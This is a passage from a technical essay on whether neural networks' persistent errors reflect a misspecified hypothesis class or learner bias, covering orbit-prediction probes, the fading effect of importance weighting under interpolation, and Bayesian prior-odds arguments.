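where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM measures the strength of the sun's gravity. When the network saw only two positions, a linear readout of its internal activity recovered the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). When it saw 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but a readout of the ellipse's dimensions reached 0.998.

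A network given 100 positions can ignore 98 of them, so the larger class also contains the Newtonian solution. Training led to ellipses because they predicted better, as a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is strong evidence for a bias instead of an inadequate class, but all the suns in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the masses varied, and two positions are not enough to determine the next one if the sun's mass is unknown. The experiment also did not test whether the Newtonian network does better on unfamiliar orbits.

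### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting the training inputs is, in theory, another test. It should change what a misspecified model converges to but not what a well-specified one does, provided the data determine the well-specified model's parameters. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained an image network to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had nearly vanished.

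They found the same with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. However, the effect took over 100 passes over the training data to fade, and people usually train such models for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments on a small scale and reached the same conclusion.

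It is tempting to conclude that the networks were well specified, but the reason is that they fitted every training example. With squared error, the weighted loss is

Σ_i w_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

and a function that fits every point makes this zero whatever the positive weights w_i are. Weights settle trade-offs between errors, and here there are no errors to trade.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never quite reaches zero, so it needs a longer argument. Let m be an example's margin, which measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and let s be the overall scale of the network's outputs. For a correctly classified example, the loss is roughly e^(−sm). Giving the example a weight of w changes this to

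w · e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − ln(w)/s)),

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln(w)/s. Once the network classifies everything correctly, it can always lower the loss by increasing s. With a weight of 256, the reduction is 0.55 when s is 10 but only 0.0055 when s is 1,000. In the limit, the boundary depends only on where the training points are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this for networks that can separate their training data.

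This also explains why weight decay restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Its penalty on large weights stops s from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit s and did not restore the effect. Batch normalization also preserved some of the effect, though they could not fully explain why. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, because it changes which points the network has to fit.

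To test whether the weights had no effect simply because their networks were expressive enough to avoid misspecification, Byrd and Lipton mislabelled 5% of the training images in each class. The network still fitted all the labels, and the weights still made no meaningful difference. If cats count 256 times as much as dogs, however, a learner that minimized the expected weighted loss would call every image a cat. With these labels, a dog has a 5% chance of being labelled a cat, so the weighted odds favour "cat" by 256 × 0.05 to 0.95, or about 13 to one. The weights had no effect because the network had memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones.

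The calculation also shows that weighting by class changes the best answer for an ambiguous input, so even a well-specified model should respond to it. The theory's test requires weights that depend on the input alone, because only those leave the best answer unchanged.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the fading effect of importance weights to the loss function's exponential tail, and replaced it with one that falls like 1/(sm)^α. A weight of w then has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), however large s becomes. With α = 1 and a weight of 256, the margin counts as 256 times smaller throughout training. On images with unbalanced classes and on photographs of faces with a spurious feature, this loss raised test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

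Reweighting the training examples can change the function an overparameterized network converges to, even when the network fits its training data perfectly under every weighting. Such a change shows that several functions in the class fit the data, not that the class is misspecified. The absence of a change doesn't show that the class is realizable either, since reweighting also has no effect on a network that has memorized random labels. Comparing results under different weightings is therefore a useful test of misspecification only for learners that cannot fit arbitrary labels.

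Reweighting may still be useful in practice. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that when training has finite length, weights can matter through their effect on the margin. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights on a learned, compact representation of the inputs. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

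### When a tiny prior weight is as bad as none

Much of this evidence points to the learner's bias rather than an inadequate hypothesis class, but one can argue that the distinction has no practical importance. If every copy of a network adopts the same shortcut, the learner behaves as if the right function had almost no prior weight. On this view, persistent shared errors count as misspecification, and it seems like a technicality to call the problem realizable because weights that training cannot reach would solve it.

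The argument is strongest when the shortcut and the right rule agree on all the source data. In the MetaShift example, both rules fit all 1,123 training pictures, and any number of additional pictures of cats on sofas would not change the odds between them. On shelf pictures, the network makes the same errors as one from a class that lacked the right rule.

Examples from the target distribution can distinguish an unfavourable prior from a hypothesis class that lacks the right rule. Suppose the right rule gives the correct animal a probability of 0.99, while the shortcut gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for every shelf picture. Each dog on a shelf then multiplies the odds in favour of the right rule by 99, which is 6.6 bits of evidence. If the prior odds against the right rule were 2^100 to one, 16 dogs would overcome them. If they were 2^10,000 to one, it would take about 1,500. If the class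 lacked the right rule, no number would be enough. An experimenter could add target examples a few at a time and use the number needed to learn the right rule as a rough measure of how unfavourable the prior was, though gradient descent may need more or fewer than Bayes' rule.

Counterexamples that are rare in the source help much more slowly. If one training picture in 10,000 showed a dog on a bed, the shortcut would lose only 0.00066 bits per picture on average, and overcoming prior odds of 2^10,000 would take about 15 million pictures. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic difficulty for AI alignment. Even when the class contains the intended solution, a Bayesian learner may at first favour a simpler, misaligned one, and training may stop before more data reverse the preference.

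How much the distinction matters also depends on whether the network keeps learning. A Bayesian learner that keeps updating has a limit on its total excess loss, so with prior odds of 2^10,000 against the right function, it might make about 1,500 confident errors on shelf pictures before it stops making them. A network whose weights are fixed after training has no such limit. Unless it can learn from examples in its prompt, it will repeat the error for as long as people use it, just as it would if the right function were missing from its class.
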